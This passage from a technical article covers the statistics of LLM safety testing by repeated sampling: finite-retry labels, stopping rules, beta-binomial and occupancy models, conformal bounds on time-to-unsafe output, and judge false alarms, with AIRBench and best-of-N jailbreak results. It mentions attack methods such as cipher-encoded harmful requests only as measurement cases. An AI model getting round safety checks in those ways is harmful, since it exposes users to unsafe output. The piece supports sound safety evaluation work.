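Such estimators are called doubly robust because they are supposed to be right if either m or φ is right. *Rescuing double robustness* (2025) gives the usual conditions, which are that labels are missing at random and that the labelled and unlabelled examples overlap. Pham and colleagues state the same guarantee for labels whose absence depends on the class, but a correct m is not always enough in that case. Suppose that half of the examples are positive, that the features don't help predict which, and that positives have a 0.5 chance of being labelled and negatives 0.25. If the developer uses a 0.5 chance for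 both classes, the estimate is 0.625, even though m is correctly 0.5 everywhere.

With finite-retry labels, the estimator is wrong even if m and the detection probability are both correct. Labelled positives raise the estimate and labelled negatives should offset this, but there are no labelled negatives. In an equal mix of prompts from the earlier groups A, where all fail rarely, and B, where a few fail often, the true share that fail within 100 runs is 0.34. After three retries, the estimator gives 0.48, even with the correct m and the correct detection probability for each group.

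### No number of clean runs confirms a negative

Medical tests can provide the confirmed negatives that retries lack. In *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, Chang and Wiens (2024) also study records that count untested patients as healthy. They assume that tests are accurate, so a patient who tests negative is a confirmed negative. In one set of simulations, where doctors tested a quarter of the patients, a model trained on the raw records had a median AUC of 0.657, compared with 0.815 for a model trained only on tested patients. Their method, which fills in the missing diagnoses with predictions and adjusts for who was likely to be tested, reached 0.787 but had a smaller gap in performance between patient groups.

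If a developer trained only on prompts with a known class, every label would be 1, because more clean runs lower the upper bound on p but never bring it to zero.

Negatives can be confirmed if the target is failure within a fixed number of runs. In the long AIRBench round, Qwen passed all 150 runs on 4,140 of the 5,694 prompts, so their labels of 0 are correct for the target "fails within 150 runs". If a tester ran a random sample of prompts 150 times each and the rest five times each, the 150-run labels would be missing completely at random, and the developer could train on the sample alone. Those labels would still not show which prompts fail within 10,000 runs.

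### When some prompts get more retries than others

Suppose that every prompt in two groups has p = 0.05, but the tester runs each prompt 20 times in one group and twice in the other. In the first group, 64% of prompts get a label of 1, compared with 10% in the second. A classifier that can tell the groups apart will score them 0.64 and 0.10. The prompts are equally dangerous, so the difference in scores reflects only the number of runs. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) warns of the same effect when researchers compare the success rates of jailbreaks.

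Chang and colleagues show that unequal testing does not create a gap in ranking performance if the groups have the same features and the same risk. Here, a classifier that could not tell the groups apart would give both a score of about 0.37. Chang and colleagues also warn that when the groups differ, medicine can enter a feedback loop in which a model underestimates the risk of undertested patients and doctors then test them even less. A tester who used the classifier's scores to set the next round of retries could start the same loop.

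Some new evaluation methods deliberately give some tasks more runs than others. In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) choose which of 70 airline customer-service tasks an AI agent should run next. Their method combines recorded features of the task, such as whether it involves a payment, with the failures seen so far and a fixed score for how much a failure would matter. They replayed 824 recorded runs and found that 50 runs chosen this way captured 86.1% of the maximum impact-weighted failures that any 50 runs could have found, compared with 24.9% for an even spread. The method is good for finding failures but poor for producing finite-retry labels. With 50 runs, at least 20 tasks get none, so a 0 for those tasks would be based on no data. Even in the full set, 24 tasks never failed, but each task had only 6 to 17 runs. A task with 17 clean runs could still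 have a failure rate of 16%, and one with six could have a rate of 39%.

If the tester sets the budgets from recorded features, such as the topic, the developer can correct for them. The simplest correction is to use only the first two runs of every prompt, so that both groups get a label of 1 about 10% of the time, but this discards most of the data. If the features determine p, the developer can instead invert the formula for each budget, since 64% after 20 runs and 10% after two both correspond to a p of about 0.05.

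Weighting works too if some prompts of every kind get 20 runs. Suppose one in ten prompts in the second group, chosen at random, gets 20 runs. Each of these can count ten times, and the target becomes failure within 20 runs. The 20-run prompts include both failures and confirmed negatives for this target, so doubly robust estimators work as intended. The developer has to treat the label of every two-run prompt as missing, even if the prompt failed, because keeping only the failures would bring back the bias.

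If no prompt in the second group gets 20 runs, there is nothing to weight. Chang and Wiens note that this often happens when people test only above some threshold of risk. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) calls it "rarely reasonable" to assume that every kind of case has some chance of being labeled when people choose which cases to label.

### Which stopping rules are harmless?

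A tester may also decide when to stop while the runs are under way. If a prompt fails f times in n runs, the probability of that record is p^f · (1 − p)^(n − f), multiplied by the probability of each decision to continue or stop. If those decisions depend only on recorded features and the outcomes so far, their probabilities do not contain p, so they cancel when the developer compares values of p. Farewell, Daniel and Seaman (2018), in *Missing at random*, give the general condition that the chance of stopping after m observations may depend on those m observations but not on the ones that would have followed.

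Fixed budgets, stopping at the first failure, and the allocation method of Maji and Ghose Chowdhury all meet this condition. So does optstop, a tool that Pilditch developed at the UK AI Security Institute and describes in *Knowing When to Stop* (2026). It stops testing an item once the estimate of its success rate is precise or stable enough. In nine trials, it would have saved 57% to 97% of the planned runs, with overall results equivalent to the full test. For estimated rates below 1%, it treats the uncertainty as five times larger so that testing continues for longer, but none of the nine trials had a rate that low.

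These rules are harmless only if the developer keeps the number of runs and analyses it properly. If every prompt has p = 0.05 and the tester stops at the first failure or after 20 runs, dividing all failures by all runs gives the correct 5%. Averaging each prompt's own failure rate gives 14.7%, because a prompt that fails on its first run counts as 100%. *Most Powerful Test Sequences with Early Stopping Options* (2021) explains that, in general, early stopping does not change which value best fits a given record but does change how the estimates vary from one test to the next.

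A finite-retry label does not include the number of runs. Stopping at the first failure doesn't change the label, since one failure is enough for a 1, but stopping after a series of clean runs can, because a later run might have failed. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference* proposes stopping once the estimated failure rate settles, which typically took 20 to 50 runs per prompt. A prompt with p = 0.01 has a 61% chance of passing all 50 runs, so its estimate could settle at zero.

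A rule can also break the condition within a single run. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) covers AI agents whose runs end before the outcome is known. Its assumptions allow a fixed limit on steps or computing power, but not a monitor that stops a run because it seems likely to fail. If the tester counted the stopped runs as passes, the results would leave out the failures the monitor had predicted.

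### Budgets that follow an unrecorded suspicion

The hardest case is when a reviewer orders more retries for prompts that seem risky but does not write down why. Suppose that in a set of similar-looking prompts, half fail on 10% of runs (p = 0.10) and the rest never fail. The reviewer can tell them apart, and orders 20 runs for each prompt in the first half and two for each in the second. Across all runs, the failure rate is 9.1%, nearly twice the true average of 5%. Of the prompts with 20 runs, 88% fail at least once, but applying that figure to the whole set would be wrong, because only 44% of all prompts would fail at least once in 20 runs. The number of runs the reviewer orders contains information about p that is not in the outcomes. *Statistical reform and the replication crisis* (2018) describes this problem for stopping rules in general.

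The reviewer could prevent this by recording a suspicion score for each prompt before testing, which would make the suspicion available as a feature. Without a score, the first two runs are still comparable across prompts, because every prompt gets them regardless of the reviewer's suspicion. But they are not enough to determine how many of the prompts run only twice would have failed within 20 runs.

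Estimating that number requires a further assumption. A Heckman-type model needs a variable that affects the budget but not p. The choice of reviewer is such a variable if the tester assigns prompts to reviewers at random and some reviewers order more retries than others. Another option is to use outside knowledge, as *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing* (2023) does for risk prediction. For a safety test, this could be the overall share of failing prompts, measured on a random sample that the reviewer did not help choose.

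## Is it better to model the retries themselves?

Modelling the retries is better than correcting the labels if testers record how many times each prompt was run and how many of those runs failed. Because it is known how test results depend on a prompt's failure probability p, a developer can estimate p directly and then calculate the chance of failure for any deployment volume N. Yes-or-no labels are enough if the classifier's features determine p. Otherwise, the developer must also estimate how much p varies among similar prompts, which requires failure counts or labels from prompts that were run different numbers of times.

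### Likelihoods for counts and labels

The likelihood of a test result is the probability that a model gives to it. To fit the model, a developer looks for the values that make the observed results as probable as possible. If a prompt fails in f of k independent runs, the likelihood is binomial:

(k choose f) · p^f · (1 − p)^(k − f)

A finite-retry label shows only whether f is above zero. Its likelihood is 1 − (1 − p)^k for a label of 1 and (1 − p)^k for a label of 0.

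To train a classifier, the developer replaces p with a prediction p(x) and minimises the negative logarithm of the likelihood. For counts, this loss is

−f log p(x) − (k − f) log(1 − p(x)),

which is the ordinary log loss added up over the single runs. Broadwater and Broadwater's classifier, which learns from each run separately, therefore already uses the count likelihood. For labels, the loss is −log(1 − (1 − p(x))^k) for a 1 and −k log(1 − p(x)) for a 0. Either way the classifier predicts p, and no one has to estimate a label frequency or a detection probability.

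The two likelihoods are the same for a prompt with no failures, so counts add information only about prompts labelled 1. If the features determine p, counts add very little when failures are rare, because a second failure almost never happens. With five runs at p = 0.01, the label keeps 98% of the count's Fisher information about p, which sets how precise an estimate can be. At p = 0.5, it keeps 16%.

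A tester who stops at the first failure can also use the count likelihood, with f = 1 and k equal to the number of runs up to and including the failure.

### Pooling prompts with different budgets

The label likelihood takes a simple form if the classifier's raw output is η = log(−log(1 − p)) instead of the usual log-odds. Statisticians call this the complementary log-log link. Since −log(1 − p) = exp(η), the chance of k clean runs is exp(−k · exp(η)), and the chance of a label of 1 is

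1 − exp(−exp(η(x) + log k)).

The number of retries, k, enters the model only as log k, which is added to the classifier's output. This term is an *offset*, a known number whose coefficient is fixed at 1. Each prompt has its own offset, so the developer can train one classifier on prompts with different numbers of retries.

In the previous section's example, both groups had p = 0.05, but one got 20 runs per prompt and the other got two. η is −2.97 for both groups. Adding log 20 gives the first group a 0.64 chance of a 1, and adding log 2 gives the second a 0.10 chance, so the whole difference in the model comes from the budgets.

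The same step converts a test result into a deployment forecast. For p = 0.001, η is −6.91. Adding an offset of log 5 gives a predicted chance of failure of 0.005, and adding log 1,000 gives 0.63. The offset puts the score on the right scale, which dividing by a constant could not do.

But the offset is right only if prompts with the same features have the same p. In group B, where a few prompts fail often and the rest never fail, the offset would give the same bad forecast as inverting the score. Training on single runs does not solve this, because it gives only the average p of similar prompts.

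### Adding a group that never fails

One remedy is to let some prompts never fail. If a share ψ of similar prompts can fail, each with probability p per run, the chance of seeing no failure in k runs is

(1 − ψ) + ψ(1 − p)^k.

For any f above zero, the chance of f failures is ψ times the binomial probability. Both ψ and p can depend on the features.

Ecologists call this an occupancy model. They visit each site several times because a species can live there and still go unnoticed on every visit. In their version, ψ is the share of sites where the species lives, and p is the chance of noticing it on one visit to such a site. The model assumes that the species neither arrives nor leaves between visits, and that nobody mistakes another species for it. The equivalent assumptions in a safety test are that the language model and its settings stay the same between runs and that the judge raises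 no false alarms. Some models of online advertising, where a click may lead to a purchase days later or never, have a similar form.

A developer can calculate the chance that a prompt can still fail after k clean runs using the formula from SAR-EM's first step, with ψ in place of y and 1 − (1 − p)^k in place of e.

Truly safe prompts are rare when a model samples its responses (see the first section). In practice, the "never-failing" group also includes prompts whose p is too small to detect, so ψ tends to rise when the tester runs every prompt more times.

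### Why counts are worth keeping

Suppose a tester has two populations of prompts and runs each prompt five times. In the first population, 30% of the prompts have p = 0.2 and the rest never fail. In the second, every prompt has p = 0.044.

| | 30% at p = 0.2 | All at p = 0.044 |
|---|---|---|
| No failures in five runs | 79.8% | 79.9% |
| Exactly one failure | 12.3% | 18.4% |
| Two or more failures | 7.9% | 1.8% |
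| At least one failure in 100 runs | 30% | 99% |

Both populations give about 20% positive labels, so a tester cannot distinguish them using yes-or-no labels from five runs, however many prompts the tester adds. But the two lead to very different results in deployment. A tester who counts how many times each prompt fails can distinguish them easily, because among 1,000 prompts, about 79 would fail at least twice in the first population and about 18 in the second.

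Labels can also distinguish the two populations if the tester allows more runs on a random subset of the prompts. With 20 runs, 29.7% of the labels in the first population would be 1, compared with 59.3% in the second.

Counts could also correct the earlier ranking error, in which labels from three runs put group B above group A. Every prompt in group A has p = 0.01. Among prompts that fail at least once in three runs, 57% in group B fail more than once, compared with only 1% in group A. This high share in B shows that a few prompts cause most of its failures. Group A is harder to estimate because only about three in 10,000 of its prompts would fail twice, so a developer would need a large sample to be sure that its failures are spread widely.

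All of this assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose that every prompt has p = 0.1 but a fixed random seed makes its five runs identical. One prompt in ten would then fail all five runs, and the rest would not fail at all. The model's estimate would be that 10% of prompts always fail and 90% are safe, although nearly all the prompts would fail at least once in 100 independent runs.

### Time to the first failure

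Davidov and colleagues predict T, the number of responses a model gives to a prompt up to and including the first unsafe one. They call T the *time-to-unsafe-sampling*. If testing stops after C safe responses, they know only that T is larger than C. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. They call such data *censored* and use methods called *survival analysis* to handle them.

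The method gives each prompt a lower bound L on T. With a target of 90%, the first failure should come no earlier than run L for at least 90% of new prompts. The first step is to train a model to predict p, using the log loss on the share of failures among 500 responses per training prompt. If runs are independent, T has a geometric distribution, and the run by which a share τ of first failures has occurred is

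log(1 − τ) / log(1 − p), rounded up.

For p = 0.001 and τ = 0.1, this is run 106. A prompt with p = 0.001 has about a 10% chance of failing within 106 runs.

These predictions may be wrong, so the second step adjusts them using held-out prompts. It uses *conformal prediction*, a family of methods that turn a model's predictions into bounds with a guaranteed error rate. For each candidate τ, Davidov and colleagues estimate how often the first failure comes before the predicted bound. They can count a prompt only if its budget C reaches the bound, so they weight each counted prompt by 1 over the probability of getting such a budget. They then choose the highest τ for which the estimated error is at most 10% at that τ and every lower one.

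This is also inverse-probability weighting, but it avoids the circularity that made the method so hard to apply to finite-retry labels. The weights depend on the chance of getting a large enough budget, which the developer sets, rather than on the chance of observing a failure.

The method assumes that the retry budget C is independent of T among prompts with the same features. A developer can set the budget based on the prompt's text, but can't adjust it based on signs of how that prompt will turn out. The developer can stop at the first failure, because T is then known. A reviewer who reads the clean responses and orders more runs when they look almost harmful would break this assumption. So would the reviewer in the previous section who acted on an unrecorded suspicion.

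If a prompt passes 50 runs, we still can't tell whether a bound of 100 was right. Davidov and colleagues therefore either run a prompt as many times as the check may need or don't run it at all. In the simplest version, a prompt's chance of selection is inversely proportional to the number of runs it needs, so each prompt has the same expected share of the budget unless its chance reaches 1. The optimised version minimises the average weight for a given total budget, which makes the chance inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs.

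For example, suppose half of the prompts need 100 runs, half need 400, and the budget is 100 runs per prompt on average. The simple version selects all of the 100-run prompts and a quarter of the 400-run prompts, with weights of 1 and 4. The optimised version selects two thirds of the 100-run prompts and one third of the 400-run prompts, with weights of 1.5 and 3. Both use 100 runs per prompt on average, but the optimised version lowers the average weight from 2.5 to 2.25 and the largest from 4 to 3.

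Smaller weights also give a stronger guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ over the data used for calibration, the share of new prompts that respect their bounds is at least

0.9 − √( (2γ² + 5) · ln(1/δ) / n ),

where n is the number of held-out prompts and γ is the largest weight. To control γ, Davidov and colleagues cap the length of a test, and with it the bound, at γ times the average budget.

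The main test used RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 99,442 sentences. Llama 3.2 1B wrote the second half of each sentence, and an automated classifier judged whether the result was toxic. The test used about 20,000 prompts for calibration, with average budgets of up to 1,200 responses per prompt and a maximum weight of 2. With these settings and δ = 0.1, the formula guarantees about 86% coverage.

The optimised method stayed close to its 90% target at every budget and varied little over five repetitions. A baseline that drew budgets at random, regardless of the prompt, gave invalid and unstable bounds when the budget was small. Without calibration, the bounds were too cautious. This may be partly because p differs among similar prompts, which makes early failures less common than the average p suggests. The optimised bounds grew with the budget and eventually became more informative than the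 uncalibrated ones.

In simulations with much rarer failures, the uncalibrated model missed the target, while the optimised method again came close to 90%. Most of the 100,000 simulated prompts had p between 0.0001 and 0.001, and a tenth had p between 0.000001 and 0.00001.

The calibration budgets don't include the roughly 25 million responses used for training (500 for each of about 50,000 prompts). The cap on the bound also seriously limits the method for rare failures. With a largest weight of 2, a bound of 10,000 runs requires an average budget of 5,000 runs per calibration prompt. Doubling the largest weight would halve this budget but weaken the guarantee.

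A classifier could flag every prompt whose bound L is below the expected number of deployed runs. However, the 90% holds on average across all new prompts, and Davidov and colleagues warn that it may not hold among prompts selected for especially high or low bounds. A low bound also doesn't prove that a prompt is dangerous, since it may only reflect a small budget.

Converting p to a bound requires independent runs, but the guarantee does not. Its proof doesn't use the geometric distribution, so runs of one prompt can depend on each other as long as they do so in the same way in deployment. The guarantee does require the prompts to be drawn independently from the same population as future ones. An attacker who keeps changing the prompts, or a gradual shift in what users ask, can break this condition.

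*How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) extends the approach to tasks that arrive one after another. The method can adjust budgets based on the outcomes of earlier tasks, but the current task gets either its full budget or none, purely at random, with a probability set in advance. When a task gets no runs, the method fills in a predicted error, and a matching correction on the other tasks keeps the overall estimate unbiased.

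They predict an upper bound on how many steps an AI agent needs to succeed. On software, document-search and instruction-following tasks, their bounds were tighter than those of a simpler calibrated method and came closer to the 90% target. They suggest the framework could also measure the time to unsafe behaviour, but did not test this. The method assumes the judge is reliable.

### Estimating how many prompts will fail

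Instead of one p for all the prompts that can fail, a developer can assume a smooth spread of values. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* uses a beta distribution, a flexible family on the interval from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. The average p is α/(α + β). Averaging the binomial likelihood over this distribution gives the beta-binomial likelihood:

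(k choose f) · B(f + α, k − f + β) / B(α, β),

where B is the beta function. Each prompt can have its own k. The paper chooses the α and β that make the observed counts most probable. For large N, the share of prompts that fail at least once is then approximately

1 − (Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)) · N^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers. The parameter α describes how many prompts have p close to zero. If α is small, there are many such prompts, and new ones keep failing long after the first runs.

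A second version multiplies the share of prompts still clean after k runs by (k/N)^α to estimate the share still clean after N runs. It depends less on the beta distribution fitting exactly, and it was usually more accurate.

The paper tested this version on 159 harmful requests and 12 combinations of attack method, model and judge. It used 100 runs per request to predict the share of requests that would fail within 1,000 runs, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. The baseline treated each request's observed failure rate as its true p, so it predicted that clean requests would never fail. Its average error was 12.04 points. The beta-binomial method's largest error was about 6 points. Its average error was 2.3 points with 50 runs per request and 1.3 with 200.

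Even ten runs could be enough. In one combination, they forecast 93.05% for 50 runs, and the true value was 93.3%. In another, the forecast was 1.8 points too high. Using only 40 of the 159 requests raised the average error to 2.9 points, and uneven budgets also raised it.

These conditions were favourable because most of the requests failed within 1,000 runs and the main forecasts went only ten times beyond the data. AIRBench is a harder case, with fewer failures and a forecast from 5 runs to 150. As a rough check based on the published totals, the table compares models whose parameters match both the share of failing responses and the number of failing prompts in the five-run round.

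| Prompts failing within 150 runs | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Number that failed in five runs | 771 | 84 |
| Forecast with a never-failing group and one p for the rest | 787 | 92 |
| Beta-binomial forecast | about 1,460 | about 210 |
| Observed in the long round | 1,554 | 290 |

A model with a never-failing group barely improves on the raw labels, because it cannot represent prompts that fail often alongside prompts that fail rarely. The beta-binomial forecast is within about 6% of the truth for Qwen and 28% too low for Gemma. The Qwen fit has α of about 0.044 and β of about 0.55, and it predicts that 38% of the prompts would fail at least once in 10,000 runs. But that forecast depends on the shape of the distribution near zero, which is hard to estimate from five-run counts.

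A pure beta distribution implies that every prompt eventually fails. The paper's appendix therefore adds a group of prompts with p = 0, such as requests that a filter always blocks, so that the forecast levels off below 100%.

In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) also recommend the beta-binomial likelihood, after finding faults in two earlier methods. The first fits a straight line to the results for different numbers of runs on a logarithmic scale. These results all come from the same samples, so their errors are correlated and differ in size, and the straight line may only hold at much larger numbers of runs. The second method sorts observed failure rates into bins before fitting a beta distribution, which puts too much weight on small values of p.

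They also give more runs to prompts where the event is rarer. Each new run goes to the prompt that seems least likely to produce the event, and ties go to the prompt with the fewest attempts. For a simpler estimator, they prove that the best number of runs for a prompt is proportional to the square root of p(1 − p)^(2N − 1), which is highest at p = 1/(2N), or 0.0005 for a forecast of 1,000 runs. Prompts that fail frequently need only a few runs because they will almost certainly fail in deployment. In simulations, the strategy helped most when a few prompts were much less likely to produce the event than the rest, but its separate effect was difficult to measure on real data.

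Both papers assume that every run is an independent draw with a fixed p. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude methods in which later attempts learn from earlier ones, such as rewriting the prompt after each refusal.

### From the whole population to one prompt

A beta-binomial fit to a set of prompts also gives an estimate for each prompt. After f failures in k runs, the expected p of a prompt is (α + f)/(α + β + k), which is never zero. With the Qwen fit above, a prompt with five clean runs has an expected p of about 0.8% and a 14% chance of failing at least once in 150 more runs. In the long round, 16.0% of such prompts failed. The estimate is much more useful than a label of "safe", but it is the same for every prompt with five clean runs, so it cannot show which of them to test again.

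To rank them, the classifier has to predict the distribution of p from the features. It could output both α and β for each prompt and train on the beta-binomial likelihood. Predicting only the average p and assuming the same spread everywhere would not be enough for groups A and B, because p is identical for all prompts in A but varies widely in B.

Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, use a numerical representation of a mathematics question to predict whether a response will be correct, incorrect or unfinished at a given length. They treat responses that reach the length limit as censored instead of wrong. A beta-binomial step then adjusts the average prediction and allows for variation in success rates that the representation doesn't explain. In tests with up to ten attempts per question, this step brought the predicted chance of at least one correct answer closer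 to the observed average. A safety classifier would have to forecast over many more attempts and for much rarer events.

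## What can no correction recover from the labels?

Without assuming how failure probabilities are distributed, no correction can recover how many prompts would fail if they were run more times than the tester ran them. It also cannot recover a kind of failure that never appeared in testing, or distinguish a rare failure from a rare mistake by the judge. Adding prompts of the same kind, each with the same few runs, does not remove any of these limits.

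### Why k runs fix only k moments

Suppose every prompt gets k runs and the tester keeps the counts. The share of prompts with exactly f failures is then the binomial likelihood, (k choose f) · p^f · (1 − p)^(k − f), averaged over all prompts. This likelihood is a polynomial in p with no power higher than p^k, so its average depends only on the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^k, which are the first k *moments* of the distribution of p. The counts also determine these moments, so the two contain the same information. For example, the average of p² is the chance that two runs of a random prompt both fail, which the tester can calculate directly from the counts.

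The share of prompts that fail within N runs is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^N, which involves powers of p up to p^N. The counts determine this share if N is at most k. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) proves that for every larger N, two distributions of p can give identical counts but different shares of failing prompts. Adding prompts makes the estimates of the first k moments more precise but doesn't provide any higher moments. *Binomial Mixture Model With U-shape Constraint* (Ye and Bickel, 2021) traces this limit to a 1963 result by Teicher. A finite-retry label contains even less information than the counts, because it keeps only the average of (1 − p)^k.

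With two runs per prompt, these two populations look the same:

| | 4% at p = 0.5, the rest never fail | 1% at p = 1, the rest at p = 0.0102 |
|---|---|---|
| No failures in two runs | 97% | 97% |
| Exactly one failure | 2% | 2% |
| Two failures | 1% | 1% |
| At least one failure in 100 runs | 4% | 64% |

In both populations, the average of p is 0.02 and the average of p² is 0.01. By a result that Singh and Singh use, these two populations are the extremes, so in any other population with the same averages, between 4% and 64% of prompts fail within 100 runs.

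A third run would distinguish the two populations, since 0.5% of prompts would fail all three times in the left column and 1% in the right. It would also fully determine the distribution on the left, because the average of p(1 − 2p)² would be exactly zero, which is possible only if every prompt has a p of 0 or 0.5. Singh and Singh allow for such exceptions, where the counts fit only one distribution, but these exceptions require exact moments. If the "safe" 96% had p = 0.0001 instead, a tester would need over a million prompts to notice from three runs each, yet 63% of the "safe" prompts would fail at least once in 10,000 runs.

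### How wide is the range on AIRBench?

Singh and Singh also give a bound that needs only the yes-or-no labels. If a share q₀ of prompts has no failures in k runs, the share with no failures after N runs lies between q₀^(N/k) and q₀. It equals q₀ if every prompt that can fail does so on every run, and q₀^(N/k) if all prompts have the same failure probability p.

Here is that bound for Broadwater and Broadwater's AIRBench prompts, going from 5 runs to 150 and ignoring sampling error. The second row also uses the average failure rate, which fixes one more number.

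| Share of prompts failing within 150 runs | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Range allowed by the five-run labels | 13.5% to 98.7% | 1.5% to 36.0% |
| Range allowed by the labels and the average rate | 13.8% to 92.5% | 1.6% to 27.7% |
| Observed in the long round | 27.3% | 5.1% |

Full counts would determine three more moments and narrow the ranges further. For 10,000 runs, the labels alone would be consistent with any value from the low end of the first row to almost 100% for both models.

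### What a parametric form adds

Two moments determine a beta distribution, and therefore all its other moments. In the two-run example, the beta distribution with the right moments predicts that about 10% of prompts will fail within 100 runs. But 4% and 64% fit the data equally well, so the choice of 10% comes entirely from assuming a beta distribution. Ye and Bickel write that such models are identifiable "thanks to the parametric assumptions". *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) has the same problem with majority votes, and uses maximum-entropy and probit models instead to complete the vote-accuracy curve.

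Another option is to assume that p has only a few distinct values. *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples* (2015) cites a 1964 theorem by Blischke, which says that the counts determine a mixture of m binomial groups if and only if the number of runs, k, is at least 2m − 1. Three runs are enough for two groups, and five are enough for three. Gormley and Frühwirth-Schnatter (2018) point out in *Mixtures of Experts Models* that two groups and two runs give three unknowns but only two equations. Assuming that one group never fails removes an unknown, so two runs then suffice, but the developer would always get the population on the left of the table above, even if the one on the right were true. That result depends on assuming both that there are two groups and that one of them never fails.

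How much such assumptions matter depends on the data. Singh and Singh used public results in which Llama-3 models attempted each problem 10,000 times. Here the event of interest is a correct answer. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the 8B model left 6.7% unsolved after 1,000 attempts. Counts of correct answers from 16 attempts per problem would be consistent with any unsolved share from 0.09% to 16.8%, even with unlimited problems. With 64 attempts per problem, the range would narrow to between 6.6% and 6.8%.

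However, 64 runs will not always be enough. When Singh and Singh kept a set of hard problems fixed and changed only the easy ones, the relative width of the range at 16 attempts changed by a factor of 28. In a safety test, the prompts that fail often could likewise affect how much we can learn from the counts about those that rarely fail.

They also checked the beta-binomial forecast, fitted to counts from 64 attempts. On three of the four datasets, it put the unsolved share 6% to 43% above the best estimate from the full data. In a safety test, overestimating this share would understate the number of failing prompts, as the forecasts for both AIRBench models did. On grade-school mathematics, it predicted that 0.001% of problems would stay unsolved, while the full-data estimate was 0.21%. The model had solved one of the problems only 13 times in 10,000 attempts and every other problem more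 than 20% of the time, and no beta distribution has that shape.

A developer can also treat the observed failure rates as the true ones, without assuming any shape for their distribution. Ye and Bickel show that the average gap between the two cumulative distributions is then at most of order 1/√k + 1/√n, where n is the number of prompts. Adding prompts shrinks only the second term. But even a tiny gap is too large when failures are rare. Moving every prompt from p = 0 to p = 0.001 changes this distance by only 0.001, but raises the share of prompts that fail at least once in 10,000 runs from zero to almost 100%.

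### Failures unlike any in the training data

Features get around the moment limit if they determine p, because similar prompts then share one value of p, and the average gives that value. If they don't, the limit applies separately to each group of similar prompts, unless the developer assumes a form that links the groups. *Maximum likelihood estimation of a finite mixture of logistic regression models* (2018) notes that even with such a form, single yes-or-no outcomes do not always identify the mixture, though repeated observations or suitable features can.

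Features mostly carry information from prompts that failed to prompts that resemble them. Broadwater and Broadwater ranked the clean AIRBench prompts only by their similarity to the five nearest failing prompts in the training data. Failures in the top tenth were 2.40 times as common as average for Qwen and 1.68 times for Gemma, only a little below the trained classifier's results. They kept prompts with the same intent out of the training data, so the resemblance extends across different requests within AIRBench, but they don't claim that it extends to new domains.

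Suppose a model answers harmful requests written in a certain cipher once in 2,000 runs on average, and the benchmark has 200 such prompts. If each prompt is run five times, there is a 61% chance that none of the 1,000 runs produces a failure. In that case the labels are the same as they would be if the cipher were harmless, and a classifier that recognises the cipher will learn to treat it as a sign of safety. If each prompt were run 10,000 times, 99% of them would fail at least once.

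Weighting can't help, because there is no observed failure to weight. A beta-binomial model gives the cipher prompts a p above zero, but that estimate comes from other kinds of prompts. The 1,000 clean runs show only that the average failure rate of cipher prompts is probably below 0.3%. If the benchmark had no cipher prompts, there wouldn't be even that bound.

Testers can sometimes estimate how much is missing from the labels, but not what is missing. The Good–Turing estimate, which ecologists use for unseen species and linguists for unseen words, uses the share of observations whose kind has appeared exactly once to estimate how often new kinds will appear. If a tester sorts failing responses by kind and 12% are the only one of their kind, about 12% of future failures should be of kinds not yet seen. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviews a guarantee that limits the error of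 this estimate. At 95% confidence, the limit is about 5 percentage points with 10,000 observations, but 52 points with 100, which is too wide to be useful.

The guarantee holds only for independent draws from the population of interest. Five failures of one prompt therefore do not count as five observations, and a benchmark does not represent real traffic. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea to situations a machine-learning system has encountered too rarely, as well as those it has never encountered.

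### False alarms grow with k

Up to this point, a label of 1 has mostly stood for a real failure. Let t be the share of real failures that the judge flags, and φ the share of acceptable responses that it flags by mistake. The chance that it flags one run of a prompt is

r = t · p + φ · (1 − p).

Retries reveal r, which equals φ for a prompt that never fails. The table shows what happens to such prompts if φ is 0.5%, and the chance that a prompt with p = 0.01 produces no real failure.

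| Runs per prompt | p = 0.01, no real failure | p = 0, at least one false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 2.5% |
| 25 | 78% | 12% |
| 150 | 22% | 53% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 99% |

More retries reduce missed failures but increase false flags. Counting the flags for each prompt doesn't solve this, because a prompt that never fails produces the same counts under this judge as a prompt with p = 0.005 would under a perfect one. For a prompt with p = 0.001, about five flags in six would be false even if the judge caught every real failure. A tester who knows the judge's true-positive rate t and false-positive rate φ can calculate p from the flag rate r as (r − φ)/(t − φ), but when p is far below φ, a small error in φ causes a large relative error in p.

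In the hand-scored AIRBench sample, the judge (GPT-4o-mini) raised 17 false alarms and missed 23 failures, for a precision of 81% and a recall of 76%. It had labelled all 17 false alarms as inadequate refusals, while the human scorer agreed with all 12 of its harmful content labels.

Those 17 false alarms were 16% of the responses that the human found acceptable. At that rate, five runs would flag 59% of safe prompts, but the judge flagged only 1.5% of all Gemma prompts in five runs, so the sample's error rates don't carry over to the full test. Even a rate of 0.5%, spread evenly, is too high for Gemma, since the judge flagged only 5.1% of prompts in 150 runs. The false alarms must be rarer than that or concentrated on certain prompts.

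Errors could plausibly concentrate on certain prompts, because judges tend to make the same mistake repeatedly. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take audio input, a human check of 500 verdicts found 43 false alarms and 3 misses. In all 43 false alarms, the model clearly refused and then discussed the topic, for example by explaining the danger. A model that answers a prompt this way once will probably do so again, and the judge may flag it each time, which would make it look as if the model often fails on that prompt.

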